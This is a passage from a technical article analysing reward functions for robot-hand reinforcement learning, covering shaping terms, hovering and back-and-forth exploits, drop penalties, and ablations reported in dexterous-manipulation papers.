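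OpenAI's formula compares the block with the same desired orientation before and after each step, so it apparently does not subtract reward for the jump in distance when the target changes. The policy can therefore collect progress reward again for each new target. For a target 90 degrees away, it gets 1.57 − 0.4 = 1.17 in progress reward plus the bonus of 5, a total of about 6.2. Renewing the progress reward in this way departs from the theorem, but it is hard to exploit because the policy must reach the current target before it gets a new one.

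Replacing the target also stops the hand from collecting the bonus repeatedly at the same target. If the target stayed fixed and the bonus could be repeated, rocking the block in and out of the tolerance twice a second would earn 10 points per second, compared with about 3 for a skilled hand that reached a new target every two seconds. The progress term would not prevent this, because its gains and losses cancel over each back-and-forth swing.

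The end of an episode is the other place where OpenAI's reward departs from the theorem. A hand that turns the block one radian closer to the target and then drops it keeps the point it earned for progress. To meet Grześ's condition, the last step would have to set the potential to zero, which for Φ = −d means adding the remaining distance to the reward. A hand that dropped the block two radians from its target would receive 2 points, and one that dropped it close to the target would receive almost nothing. This correction would make the shaping total equal for both hands, so that only the bonuses and the drop penalty separate them. Without it, the distortion within one target is at most π, which is less than one success bonus and less than a sixth of the drop penalty.

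The progress reward is therefore a fairly safe addition to a task defined by bonuses and drops. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the task itself rewards skilful handling. A policy that reaches its targets by batting the block around the palm receives as much reward as one that turns it neatly between the fingertips.

### Hovering just short of the target

The policy receives the closeness reward at every step, even when the cube is standing still, so the reward is not potential-based. Handa and colleagues used a version that gives 1/(d + 0.1) per step, plus a bonus of 250 when d falls below 0.1 radians.

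A hand that holds the cube at 0.11 radians, just outside the bonus zone, earns 1/0.21, or about 4.76 per step. If it finishes, it receives 250, but then a new target appears and the closeness term drops. On a steady path from 1.5 radians to 0.1, that term averages

ln(1.6/0.2) / 1.4 ≈ 1.49 per step

If each target takes n steps, finishing earns 250/n + 1.49 per step. This equals the 4.76 from hovering when

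n = 250 / (4.76 − 1.49) ≈ 76

A hand that can hover indefinitely earns more reward by hovering than by finishing, unless it needs fewer than 76 steps per target. At 20 policy steps per second, the rate in NVIDIA's original Allegro Hand task, 76 steps take 3.8 seconds.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. In the table, each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Break-even steps per target | Seconds at 20 steps per second |
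|---|---|---|
| Start at 1.5 radians, bonus below 0.1, no discounting | 76 | 3.8 |
| Start at 2.2 radians, the average for a random target | 69 | 3.5 |
| Discount factor of 0.998 | 82 | 4.1 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 120 | 6 |
| Bonus below 0.4 radians, hovering at 0.41 | 277 | 14 |

Discounting favours finishing because a hand close to the target can get the reward of 250 immediately, while the reward for hovering builds up slowly. Handa and colleagues needed a discount factor of 0.998, rather than 0.99, to train their policy network with memory. By this calculation, the higher factor also makes hovering more attractive.

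The tolerance has the largest effect. With a bonus zone of 0.4 radians, the best hovering spot yields only 1.96 per step, so hovering yields more reward than finishing only if the hand is very slow. DeXtreme's two printed thresholds, 0.1 for the bonus and 0.4 for a new target, therefore lead to quite different conclusions about how strongly the reward favors hovering.

The risk of dropping the cube could matter even more than speed, because turning the cube to a new target is riskier than holding it still. Suppose a hand needs 40 steps per target, which is fast enough that reaching targets would earn clearly more than hovering if it never dropped the cube. Suppose also that a drop ends the episode and that hovering never causes one. With γ at 0.998, hovering forever earns more once the chance of a drop exceeds about 5.5 per cent per target. A policy in the middle of training could easily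 drop the cube more often than that.

### What the time-outs change

The calculations so far assume that the hand can hover forever, but the code behind this reward limits how long an episode can last. In one mode, the episode has a fixed length, so the rewards for hovering and for finishing stop at the same time, and the break-even point hardly changes.

In the mode that counts consecutive successes, reaching a target resets the timer, so a hand that never reaches one receives no reward after the first time-out. With a limit of 160 steps (OpenAI's eight seconds at 20 steps per second), hovering for the whole period yields a reward of at most 762. A slow hand that takes 100 steps per target receives about 399 for each one, so it overtakes the hovering hand at its second target. Hovering is therefore no longer the best strategy, even for a hand well past the break-even point.

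A hand can still gain by delaying, though. It could hover until the timer had nearly run out, then turn the cube the last hundredth of a radian, collect the bonus and start a new timer. The average reward per step would be:

| Steps needed per target | Finish at once | Hover, then finish at step 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.74 | 5.51 |
| 100 | 3.98 | 4.28 |

The 76-step threshold still matters, but it now marks where the best time to finish changes. Below it, the policy earns the most reward by finishing promptly, and above it, by finishing as late as the timer allows.

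A cap on the number of targets rewards delay in fast hands too. Finishing the last target brings a reward of 250 and ends the episode, so the hand gains nothing by hurrying. With γ at 0.998 and a cap of 50 targets, a hand that needs 40 steps per target would maximize its return by finishing the first 44 promptly and delaying each of the last six. Performance would drop only slightly, but an observer might well mistake the delay for hesitation or a failing grip.

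A time-out incurs half the fall penalty, which NVIDIA's listing sets to zero by default, so the only deterrent is the lost future reward. Some PPO software removes even that, because it treats a time-out as an interruption and adds the value network's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With that setting, hovering is again worth almost as much as if it could continue forever.

Handa and colleagues count consecutive targets reached and stop the trial when the object has been stuck for more than 80 seconds, so a hand that hovered near the target without ever reaching it would score zero. A hand that reached its targets late could still score well, and only the time per target would show the delay.

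Potential-based shaping would remove the reward for hovering. If a developer used 1/(d + 0.1) as the potential Φ and gave only F as the shaping reward, holding the cube at 0.11 radians would earn about −0.01 per step instead of 4.76. Turning the cube from half a turn away to the edge of the bonus zone would earn a total of about 4.7, once per target. That is a weak signal next to a bonus of 250, so the developer would probably have to rescale the two.

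### Clipping the speed of rotation

Continuous rotation has no target, so a policy can't collect reward by hovering near one. The rotation-rate reward, if unmodified, is also hard to exploit by turning the object back and forth. Rotation rate summed over time equals net rotation, so a forward turn followed by an equal backward turn earns a total of zero, apart from a small difference due to discounting.

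Developers may limit the reward so that the policy does not gain by spinning the object violently. Suppose the limits are −0.5 and 0.5, with speed in radians per second and 20 steps per second. The hand turns the object forward at 0.5 radians per second for ten steps, which is 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees), and then turns it back by the same angle in a single step.

| Movement | Speed (radians per second) | Reward without limits | Reward with limits |
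|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps forward | 0.5 | +5 | +5 |
| One step back | −5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Net rotation of zero | | 0 | +4.5 |

The hand earns 4.5 every 11 steps, or 0.41 per step, while the object ends each cycle where it started. Steady rotation at the limit would earn 0.5 per step, so this back-and-forth motion is not the best possible strategy, but it may be the best one the policy can find. Steady rotation requires finger gaiting, whereas a hand can turn an object 14 degrees and back without lifting any fingers. A policy that had learned a halting gait averaging 0.3 radians per second would earn more by switching to the back-and-forth motion.

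Penalties on effort and on the object's linear speed would reduce the net reward from the snap. The size of the reduction depends on the penalties' weights and on how hard the fingers have to work to reverse the object so quickly.

Klassen's slides describe a similar fault. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step subtracts 1 from the reward and a step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat them indefinitely. With a potential, the step back also subtracts the 3, so the round trip gives a total of −2.

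The bicycle reward ignored backward movement, and clipping ignores most of a fast backward movement. A developer can avoid this and keep the speed limit by clipping only the reward for forward movement. The snap back would then subtract the full 5, and the cycle's total reward would be zero.

### What a drop costs

Reaching a target 90 degrees away gives a total reward of about 6.2, including the progress reward, so OpenAI's drop penalty of 20 cancels the reward for a little over three such targets.

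A skilled policy loses much more future reward when a drop ends the episode. Suppose the hand reaches a target every 25 steps (two seconds) and would reach all 50 without a drop. With γ at 0.998, the discounted future rewards total about 110 at the start of the episode. An early drop therefore reduces the return by about 130, of which the explicit penalty is only 15 per cent. With three targets left, the remaining rewards total about 17, slightly less than the penalty.

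For a beginner, the 20 points are nearly the whole cost of a drop, so the explicit penalty matters most early in training. Whether it helps at that stage is less clear. Suppose that every attempt to turn the block to its target ends either in success or in a drop. An attempt then pays, on average, only if the chance p of success satisfies

6.2p > 20(1 − p)

which means p has to be above about 76 per cent. Below that, holding the block still for eight seconds earns more, because OpenAI's reward has no charge for running out of time. Smaller movements face the same difficulty. Turning the block half a radian closer and then keeping still is worthwhile only if the risk of a drop is below about 2.4 per cent.

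With these figures, a drop penalty could keep an untrained policy stuck in the motionless grip, though OpenAI's policies did learn to turn the block. The arithmetic assumes a fixed risk of dropping it, but in training the policy can gradually reduce that risk while earning reward for small amounts of progress.

DeXtreme's reward has no drop penalty, but even a policy early in training loses future reward if it drops the cube. Holding the cube still at 2.2 radians from its target earns about 0.43 per step from the closeness term, or roughly 60 over 160 steps. A success earns 250. Assuming again that every attempt ends in success or a drop, trying has a higher expected reward than holding still once the chance of success exceeds about one in five. This reward is far more favourable to clumsy early attempts than OpenAI's but, unlike OpenAI's, it also rewards hovering.

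The position term, which is meant to keep the cube in the hand, can make dropping it more rewarding than holding on. At half a turn from the target, the closeness term adds 0.31 per step, and the position term subtracts 0.1 for every centimetre the cube is out of place. If the cube has slid five centimetres and stays there, the policy loses about 0.19 per step, or roughly 26 points over 160 steps. If the cube falls, the policy loses only about 5 points on the way down, and then the episode ends. A policy that could not push the cube back into place would therefore score higher by dropping it.

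## Unintended strategies that developers have reported

Most of the evidence about what policies learn in practice comes from developers' own remarks, usually a sentence or two explaining why they added or replaced a reward term. The details matter because an apparent exploit can turn out to be a problem with transfer to real hardware, or even a skill that the developers are pleased with.

### An object that vibrates in place

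In *Rotating without Seeing*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained an Allegro Hand to turn objects by touch alone. The object lies in the palm, where it can slide and roll, and sixteen on-off sensors on the palm and fingers register contact. The team tried the same rotation-rate reward as Hora, ω · k, with the angular velocity ω taken directly from the simulator. This reward often led to unwanted motion, such as an object vibrating around one pose.

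In principle, vibration should earn nothing under this reward because the forward and backward turns cancel, but this holds only if the velocity readings match the object's actual movement. Yin and colleagues found the readings very noisy, which they attributed to the object's complex motion. Errors that were too high as often as too low would average out, so for vibration to earn reward, the errors must have favoured the wanted direction.

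Timing is one way this could happen. Their simulator advances in steps of a sixtieth of a second, and the policy acts on every sixth step. Suppose the reward uses only the velocity at that sixth step. An object that turns forward at 1 radian per second during the sixth step, and backward at 0.2 radians per second during the other five, would end up where it started but earn as much as an object turning steadily at 1 radian per second.

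Yin and colleagues repaired the reward by measuring the rotation itself. At each policy step, they pick a random direction at right angles to the rotation axis and treat it as an arrow fixed to the object. They then measure the angle Δθ that the arrow has turned through by the next step. The reward is

r_rot = clip(Δθ, −c₁, c₁)

where c₁ limits the reward for one step. For a vibrating object, Δθ averages about zero, whatever velocity the simulator reports. They found that the new reward gave consistent rotation across training runs, but the remark comes without a count of how many runs vibrated under either version. The limit is the same in both directions, so a slow forward turn followed by a quick snap back could still earn reward.

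The vibration is hard to classify without knowing how much reward it earned. If the vibrating policies earned a lot, they had found a physics exploit, since the reward came from an error in the simulator. If they earned little, they had failed to learn, possibly because the noise hid the benefit of turning the object. The same repair would help in both cases.

### An object that swings past its target

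Chen, Tippur and colleagues describe a different back-and-forth motion in *Visual Dexterity*. Their reward combined a closeness term with a bonus for success, which at first required only that the object's orientation be within a tolerance of the target. In simulation, the fingers steadied the object once it was close, but on the real robot they often failed to stop in time, so the object overshot and swung back and forth around the target.

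The developers blame control delays, noisy observations and differences between simulated and real dynamics. The success test probably contributed too. Success earned the full bonus and ended the training episode, so a policy could sweep the object through the target at speed without having to control it afterwards.

The new test requires the orientation to be within tolerance and both the fingers and the object to be almost still. It checks the fingers' joint velocities, the size of the policy's latest command, and the object's linear and angular velocity. A policy can no longer get the bonus by sweeping through the target. The real robot cannot measure the object's speed directly, but Chen, Tippur and colleagues found that the estimated orientation error and the size of the commands were enough to decide when to stop.

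The same policy behaved well in the simulator where it earned its reward, so the swinging was not strictly an exploit. The old test did not require the hand to stop at the target, but the simulated hand happened to stop there anyway. Some tasks never require stopping. OpenAI, for example, counted a success each time the block passed through the target orientation and, as Chen, Tippur and colleagues point out, never trained its policy to stop there. They found stopping harder to learn, but argue that a robot must be able to hold a tool in the right pose.

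They describe the repair qualitatively, and it did not completely remove the problem. Overshooting still caused some of the failures they observed in trials with rigid fingertips. Soft fingertips, which grip better and give a little on contact, reduced overshooting.

### Fingers that avoid the object

Chen, Tippur and colleagues also report that the fingers barely touched the object during training unless the reward penalised the distance between the fingers and the object. The other reward terms probably discouraged early contact. The reward penalised energy use and pushing the object too far from the hand, which also ended the episode. An untrained hand that touched the object risked both penalties and had little chance of turning it the right way. If it kept its fingers clear, it could keep receiving the reward for however close the object already was to the target orientation.

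Abuelsamen describes a similar problem in PhysHOI, which trains simulated human figures to reproduce recorded interactions with objects. Touching an object tends to knock it off its recorded path, which lowers the reward, so the policy learns not to touch it. To prevent this, PhysHOI's reward includes a term for making the right contacts.

A penalty on distance brings the fingertips to the object, but it does not determine which part of the finger moves it. When Chen, Tippur and colleagues trained their robot hand to turn objects in the air, they added one penalty for using a finger's penultimate joint instead of its tip and another for letting the object touch the table. They did not consider the joint penalty critical, but it made the behaviour look more natural. Their released code omits the joint penalty, so a developer who reuses the code may see less natural movement without knowing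 why.

### Rewarding only fingertip grasps

Khandate, Haas-Heger and Ciocarlie (2021), in *On the Feasibility of Learning Finger-gaiting In-hand Manipulation with Intrinsic Sensing*, set stricter conditions on contact. They wanted a simulated hand to keep turning an object in any hand position, so the policy could not rely on the palm for support. Their reward depends on the grasp:

- r = min(0.5, ω · k) if at least three fingertips touch the object and its rotation axis is within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of the wanted axis
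- r = min(0, ω · k) otherwise

For an object turning at 2 radians per second, this gives:

| Grasp | Turning forward | Turning backward |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more fingertips, axis aligned | +0.5 | −2 |
| Too few fingertips, or axis tilted | 0 | −2 |

This limit, unlike Yin and colleagues', applies only to forward rotation, so the hand gains nothing by snapping the object back, even if it lifts a finger first.

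Khandate and colleagues clip the reward "to avoid local optima and idiosyncratic behaviors", but do not describe the behaviours. Violent spinning is a reasonable guess, since an uncapped reward for speed would favour it.

In *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023), the DLR group gives another reason to limit the reward. A cap on the reward per step makes the policy work across the whole range of randomised physics, instead of earning very high rewards in a few settings. For example, without a cap, a policy that turns an object at 3 radians per second in one tenth of the settings and fails in the rest averages 0.3, which beats a policy that manages 0.25 everywhere. With a cap of 0.5, the first policy's average falls to 0.05, while the second's stays at 0.25.

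Khandate and colleagues present the fingertip rule as a design goal, not as a fix for behavior they had seen. They explain that the policy receives the reward only if only the fingertips touch the object. But the printed formula counts fingertips and has no condition for the palm, so as written it would also reward a hand that pressed the object against its palm with three fingertips.

In one reported case, policies learned an unintended strategy when every training episode began with the same grasp, with all the fingers on the object. They turned the object as far as they could without lifting a finger, then dropped it. The reward formula had no drop penalty, so dropping the object at that point lost little reward.

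The researchers fixed the problem without changing the reward. They placed the object and the fingertips at random, let the simulation settle, and kept the result as a starting position if the object came to rest in a stable grasp. Starting from these varied grasps, the policies learned finger gaiting and earned much higher returns. Learning curves for several objects support this result, so the case is one of the better documented. As in Wang and colleagues' pen-spinning work, the original behaviour was a local optimum, since the unchanged reward already favoured gaiting.

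### Friction and force that work only in simulation

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, reports physics exploits in picking objects up from a table, though not in turning them in the hand. Policies frequently learned to exploit the simulator's physics, typically its unrealistic friction. Some used precarious two-finger pinches, and others relied on particular contact points. The team warns that such grips often fail badly on a real hand.

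Unrealistically high friction in simulation makes a pinch attractive because a light squeeze is enough to hold the object. A 100-gram object weighs about 1 newton, so each of two fingertips has to support about half a newton through friction. With a simulated friction coefficient of 1, each fingertip needs to press with about 0.5 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.3, each needs about 1.6 newtons, so the grip that worked in simulation lets the object slip. A penalty on effort can make this worse, because it favours the lightest squeeze that holds the object in simulation.

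The team's main fix was to change how episodes start. The simulator drops objects of varying mass, shape and friction into the upturned hand, and the policy has to catch and hold them. Because the palm can carry the object's weight, a pinch that depends on friction loses much of its advantage over a whole-hand grip. According to *Closing the Reality Gap*, this discourages exploits and produces more human-like grasps.

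The description of the repair does not include a count of pinches before and after the change. The reward also contains terms that could discourage a pinch even if the starting position stayed the same. One penalises the hand when its four fingers bend by different amounts, as they would if only one pressed against the thumb. Others reward the fingers for matching a commanded torque and contact force.

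Unrealistic friction is sometimes deliberate. Abuelsamen notes that ManipTrans, which trains robot hands to follow recorded human motions, sets friction above its real value as a substitute for modelling soft skin. This may be a sensible approximation, but it gives the policy more grip than a real surface would.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) also uses a simplified simulation, in this case to train a hand to turn a nut. The simulated nut has no thread. It is hinged to a fixed base and can only rotate, so the hand never has to hold it up. The reward increases with rotation and includes penalties for energy use and instability. The researchers made the nut extra thick to stop the policy from learning to push hard from below.

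Such a push would work in simulation probably because the hinge keeps the nut in place however hard a finger presses. A policy could therefore jam a fingertip against the underside and drag the nut round by friction. On a real bolt, a strong push along the axis would increase the friction in the thread and make the nut harder to turn. If the energy penalty depends on mechanical work, a steady push would also incur very little penalty. A thicker nut gives the fingers taller sides to push against.

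Hsieh and colleagues mention the problem in a single sentence, so it is unclear whether they had seen the behaviour or only expected it. Their results on real nuts do not test the fix, because they used the simulated policy to help a human operator collect demonstrations and then trained the final policy on those.

The developers also dealt with some unwanted behaviour by ending episodes early. An episode stops if the thumb or index finger moves more than 7 centimetres from the nut, or if the nut stays still or the contact forces stay near zero for 3.5 seconds. These rules cut off future reward for a hand that drifts away or does nothing, without adding another term to the reward formula.

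### Throws and apparent luck

Some behaviour looks suspicious but isn't clearly an exploit. In *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, a simulated Shadow Hand facing upwards learned to throw an object into the air with a spin and catch it as it reached the target orientation. The developers call this a dexterous skill, but they also considered whether the policy was exploiting the simulator.

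The developers considered whether the policy succeeded because the objects were too light. The training objects weighed 50 to 150 grams, so the developers tested the policy on objects of 300 to 500 grams. It still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the original objects under fixed physics. They also found that the hand's forces were realistic, and concluded that the evidence pointed away from an exploit but did not rule one out.

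Those checks mainly address strength, but timing could be a bigger obstacle. A toss 10 centimetres high lasts about 0.29 seconds, so a half-turn in the air requires a spin of about 11 radians per second. At that speed, the object stays within the 0.1-radian tolerance for only 18 milliseconds, or about one step of a policy running at 60 steps per second. Even a short delay in a real hand could spoil the catch.

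The success test also checks only orientation, so a thrown object could pass it in mid-air even if the hand never caught it. The later test in *Visual Dexterity* requires the object to be almost still, which would rule out most such throws.

Khandate and colleagues contrast their own policies with this throwing behaviour because they want the hand to keep a stable grasp that can withstand a push at any moment. Two teams can therefore agree on what a policy did and how much reward it earned, but disagree about whether the behaviour is a skill or an exploit.

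In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues also examined whether the hand might be tumbling the object at random and stopping when it happened to come close to its target. They suspected this because the object did not always seem to be moving towards the target. In repeated filmed trials from the same starting position, the object moved in much the same way each time if the target was the same, but differently if the target changed. Random tumbling would not produce this pattern. Other developers could easily copy this check because it requires no access to the reward or the simulator.

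### How far case reports can be trusted

One credible report is enough to show that a reward can lead to a particular behaviour, but similar reports from separate teams are stronger evidence. For example, *Closing the Reality Gap* describes rewards that led policies to hold the object still, and according to Abuelsamen, RotateIt does too.

Case reports do not show how often a behaviour occurs. Measuring this would require counting training runs with and without the behaviour, and developers often train only a few policies for each condition. Both *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* and Chen, Lu and colleagues used three random seeds. If an exploit appears in none of three runs, its true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

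The causes that developers name are also uncertain, because developers may change several things before the behaviour disappears. A comparison that changes only one reward term is easier to interpret. In one such comparison, Chen, Lu and colleagues' grasp-quality reward raised success on a real hand with standard fingertips from 24 to 56 per cent.

Most failures that developers fix before publication probably go unrecorded. A paper describes the system that worked, and usually mentions a discarded reward only to explain the final formula. If a developer stops a strange behaviour by doubling a reward weight, the published table gives the new weight but not the reason for it.

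Released code may contain traces of earlier attempts, such as the zero-weighted terms in DeXtreme and in Wang and colleagues' pen-spinning code. Abuelsamen found a third case, a zero-weighted fall penalty in DexPBT. Its developers may have switched it off because it made the hand too cautious, or they may never have used it, and the zero weight is consistent with both. Papers can also leave out more basic information. Abuelsamen could find the number of trials behind a reported success rate in only 70 of 113 papers.

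Developers are also more likely to report failures they can see. A vibrating object is obvious on video, but a fingertip that has sunk two millimetres into a cube is not. Abuelsamen found that papers rarely report this overlap, and the ones that do have not measured it in the physics that produced the motion. TopoRetarget, for example, limits overlap when it adapts human motions for a robot hand, but does not measure it again after a policy has learned to follow them. Excessive squeezing is also hard to see, so the shortage of reports is only weak evidence that it is rare.

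## Experiments that change one reward term

In an ablation, a developer trains policies with and without a reward term, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. In one ablation, a penalty for letting the object touch a table had an especially large effect.

### The table as an extra finger

Chen, Tippur and colleagues wanted a downward-facing hand to turn objects in the air, but they trained all their policies with a table below the hand. Their original reward had no term for touching the table, and the resulting policies relied on the table and consistently dropped the object without it. They then subtracted 1 from the reward for every step in which the object touched the table. Policies trained with this penalty succeeded in 87 per cent of in-air attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent for policies trained without it.

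The policies trained without the penalty did well on their own reward function, which rewarded bringing the object to its target orientation, keeping the fingertips close to it, saving energy and keeping the object within reach. A hand can do all of this while a table steadily supports the object, and lifting the object would have added effort and risk for no extra reward. The developers had also reported turning objects on the table as a success, and they considered it a fault only when they wanted the hand to work without support.

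The penalty is small next to the success bonus of 800. The policy acts 12 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a success after seven seconds (84 steps) adds about 344 to the discounted return from the start. Touching the table for the whole seven seconds subtracts about 57. A policy that could succeed only with the table would therefore get a much higher return by using it than by failing in the air.

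A small penalty was probably enough because an object dropped during training landed on the table, where the hand could pick it up and continue. Earlier work without a table had needed carefully chosen starting poses and a gradual increase in gravity to train the same skill.

With the penalty as an incentive to lift the object, the four-fingered hand learned to turn it in the air, but the three-fingered hand did not. Lifting does not seem to have reduced accuracy much, since orientation errors on the table stayed similar after the change.

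The supplement does not report how many training runs or which objects the two percentages are based on. The final camera-based policy succeeded in only 72.3 per cent of 1,200 simulated trials with 12 objects, so the 87 per cent may come from the teacher policy or from easier objects. A gap of 83 points is still very unlikely to be due to chance. According to Abuelsamen, the setting that enables the table penalty is off by default in the code.

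### Changing the other weights

Chen, Tippur and colleagues also varied the weights of five other terms, one at a time, using a single duck-shaped object and no domain randomisation. Raising the success bonus helped up to a point, but too large a bonus made learning worse. The closeness term followed the same pattern, with performance declining once its weight passed 1.

Policies learned fastest with no energy penalty, more slowly as its weight rose, and eventually not at all. The published reward subtracts 20 times the product of the joints' speed and torque. A single joint turning at 1 radian per second against 0.1 newton-metres would therefore reduce the reward by 2 per step, while the closeness term can add at most 2.5. With a penalty this large, movement is worthwhile mainly because it can lead to the success bonus, which an untrained hand almost never reaches.

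The sweep measured learning in simulation, where motors do not overheat and sudden movements do no damage, so zero may not be the best weight for a real robot.

The developers had said that the fingers barely touched the object without a penalty on fingertip distance, but in the sweep, learning was fairly insensitive to the weight of that penalty. Setting the weight to zero mainly made the learning curves much more variable. Some runs may have discovered contact by chance while others did not, but we can't tell from the averaged description.

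### When holding still pays

RotateIt starts the penalty on unwanted rotation at zero and raises it gradually so that the policy doesn't learn only to hold the object still. Abuelsamen reports that this happened when the full penalty was applied from the start. An untrained hand rarely turns an object about only one axis, so its early attempts incur the penalty before they earn much reward.

The gradual version ends with the same reward weight that caused the stall. If, at that weight, the trained hand receives more reward for turning the object than for holding it still, the motionless grip was only a local optimum.

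*Closing the Reality Gap* describes a similar stall in a five-fingered hand that rotates a cube in quarter turns. The reward included a term for returning the cube to a reference position. This term dominated early in training, and the policy avoided rotating the cube because doing so could reduce the position reward.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. It uses DeXtreme's position penalty of 10 per metre and its rotation term, 1/(d + 0.1), because the original position formula has not been published. The cube starts a quarter turn from its target, and every 0.1 radians of rotation pushes it 5 millimetres out of place. The table gives the change in reward per step compared with holding still.

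| Turn towards target | Displacement | Rotation reward | Position penalty | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radians | 5 mm | +0.038 | −0.05 | −0.012 |
| 0.2 radians | 10 mm | +0.081 | −0.10 | −0.019 |
| 0.4 radians | 20 mm | +0.188 | −0.20 | −0.012 |
| 0.8 radians | 40 mm | +0.550 | −0.40 | +0.150 |

Turning the cube less than about 27 degrees earns the policy less reward than not turning it. A complete quarter turn with the cube back in place would earn a bonus of 250, but a policy that improves through small changes has no incentive to start turning.

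The developers' solution was to multiply the two terms together:

r = 1/(|d| + ε) × 1/(1 + e^(400(x − 0.05)))

Here x is the distance from the reference position, apparently in metres. The second factor drops sharply, from 0.98 at 4 centimetres to 0.5 at 5 centimetres and 0.02 at 6 centimetres. Small displacements therefore barely reduce the reward. With ε set to 0.1, the four net changes in the table become +0.038, +0.081, +0.188 and +0.529, so the reward now increases at every point between holding still and turning the cube.

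The merged formula can still reward hovering. The bonus requires an error below 0.3 radians, and holding the cube just outside that limit earns about 2.4 per step. With the same ε, hovering earns more than finishing only if the hand needs more than about 175 steps per quarter turn, so a reasonably quick policy should earn more by finishing.

The only evidence for this repair is a short explanation, with no measured comparison of the two formulas. *Closing the Reality Gap* removes reward terms one at a time only in its grasping task, where the hand should squeeze with a commanded force. With rewards for both contact force and joint torque, the measured force ranged from 44.5 to 93.9. Without the torque term it ranged from 37.3 to 70.0, and without the force term from 38.5 to 47.1. The two terms together produced a wider range of forces than either alone, but these figures do not show whether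 the hand held objects more safely.

### A rotation rate or a moving target

*AnyRotate* compares its moving target, which stays ahead of the object as it turns, with a reward for angular velocity. The hand had to hold the object with its fingertips in many different positions, so a small mistake could easily make it drop the object.

With a single rotation axis, the velocity reward taught the hand to rotate the object, but the hand reached almost no targets in a row. With arbitrary axes, training usually stalled with the hand holding the object securely and hardly turning it. Training with the moving target succeeded in both settings.

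The developers suspect that the risk of dropping the object made the policy too cautious. They add that when an object barely moves, its measured rotation axis is noisy, so the velocity reward gives little guidance on how to get it moving. A velocity reward also ends when the object stops, whereas a closeness reward stays slightly higher at every later step, even after a turn of only five degrees.

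However, the teacher policy also receives the current target orientation as an input, so some of the benefit may come from this extra information rather than the reward. Counting successive targets also favours the policy that trained on targets. The stall with arbitrary axes is stronger evidence, because a hand that barely turns the object fails by either measure. Velocity rewards can still work in some settings; Hora used one successfully for a single axis with the hand facing upwards.

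### Adding penalties gradually

Even with a moving target, other reward terms in *AnyRotate* could encourage a motionless grip. The contact terms reward touching the object with the fingertips and penalise touching it with other parts of the hand. The stability terms penalise fast rotation, effort and departures from a standard hand pose. Holding the object still between the fingertips satisfies nearly all of these terms.

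The developers thought these terms helped transfer to a real hand, so they kept them but multiplied them by a factor that grows with the average number of rotations per episode. A policy that cannot yet turn the object therefore trains almost entirely on the rotation reward and the penalty for early failure. If the hand later stops turning the object, the factor falls and the terms' incentive to stay still weakens. The learning curves show that this schedule helped.

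ViserDex, which reorients objects using camera images, also adjusts its training as the policy improves. Its schedule changes the weight on the regularisation terms (penalties that keep movements smooth and moderate), the delay before commands take effect, and the time between successes. Abuelsamen reports that training fails completely without the regularisation part of this schedule.

Applying the full penalties from the start most likely discouraged early movement too strongly, as in RotateIt. ViserDex's result therefore supports introducing the penalties gradually rather than leaving them out. A developer who tested a penalty only at its final weight might conclude that it was harmful, when the hand just needed to learn to move first.

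### Rewarding a secure grip

Hardware results are available for the grasp-quality reward of Chen, Lu and colleagues, which measures how well the fingertips could resist a disturbance in their weakest direction. The reward is computed from M = GGᵀ, where G is a matrix built from the contact positions. The six eigenvalues of M describe how strongly the contacts can push or twist the object in different directions, and the reward increases with the smallest one.

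In the developers' example, this value was 5.3 times higher for four well-spread fingers than for three fingers without the thumb. A reward based on it could discourage finger gaiting, so the developers limited the term to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that it wouldn't outweigh rotation.

The tests used a real Allegro Hand with two kinds of fingertip. The "aligned" fingertip is silicone, curved along the direction the object should roll and flat across that direction. Each row below covers three objects, four palm angles and policies from three training runs.

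| Fingertip | Grasp-quality reward | Success | Average rotation | Average holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24% | 0.78 turns | 16.6 s |
| Standard | Yes | 56% | 1.25 turns | 22.7 s |
| Aligned | No | 64% | 1.06 turns | 26.1 s |
| Aligned | Yes | 83% | 1.27 turns | 31.1 s |

The reward helped with both fingertips and on all three objects. With the aligned fingertip, the extra rotation came from holding the objects for longer. The average rotation divided by the average holding time was about 0.041 turns per second both with and without the reward.

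The success rates also seem to measure holding time more than their definition suggests. The stated rule counts a trial as a success if the hand holds the object for at least 10 seconds and rotates it by at least 0.15 turns. But for every object and condition in this comparison, the success rate equals the share of trials that reached the time limit of about 35 seconds. With the standard fingertip and no grasp-quality reward, 26 of the 36 cylinder trials ended early, but those 26 still lasted about 21 seconds on average, so many of them should have passed the stated rule.

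The rotation term in Chen, Lu and colleagues' reward is proportional to the square of the forward speed and is zero for backward rotation, so it does not penalise turning the object back. Swinging the object forward and backward at 1 radian per second, with half the time spent in each direction, gives an average of 0.5 before weighting, while steady rotation at 0.5 radians per second gives 0.25. The penalties on effort and hand pose may prevent this swinging, and Chen, Lu and colleagues do not report it. They describe a policy trained without the grasp-quality reward that left a cuboid motionless for a whole trial. Their experiment therefore shows that adding the grasp-quality reward helped alongside this particular rotation term, and the gain could be smaller with one that subtracts backward movement.

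Replacing the standard fingertip raised success by 40 points, more than the 32 points gained from the grasp-quality reward. With that reward, success was 83 per cent for the aligned shape, 53 for a spherical one, 49 for a flat one and 43 for a cylinder turned the other way. An unsuitable fingertip with the improved reward did worse than the aligned fingertip without it. The developers trained policies with and without the term for all four shapes, but compared the two rewards only for the standard and aligned fingertips.

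### Using the task reward as a check

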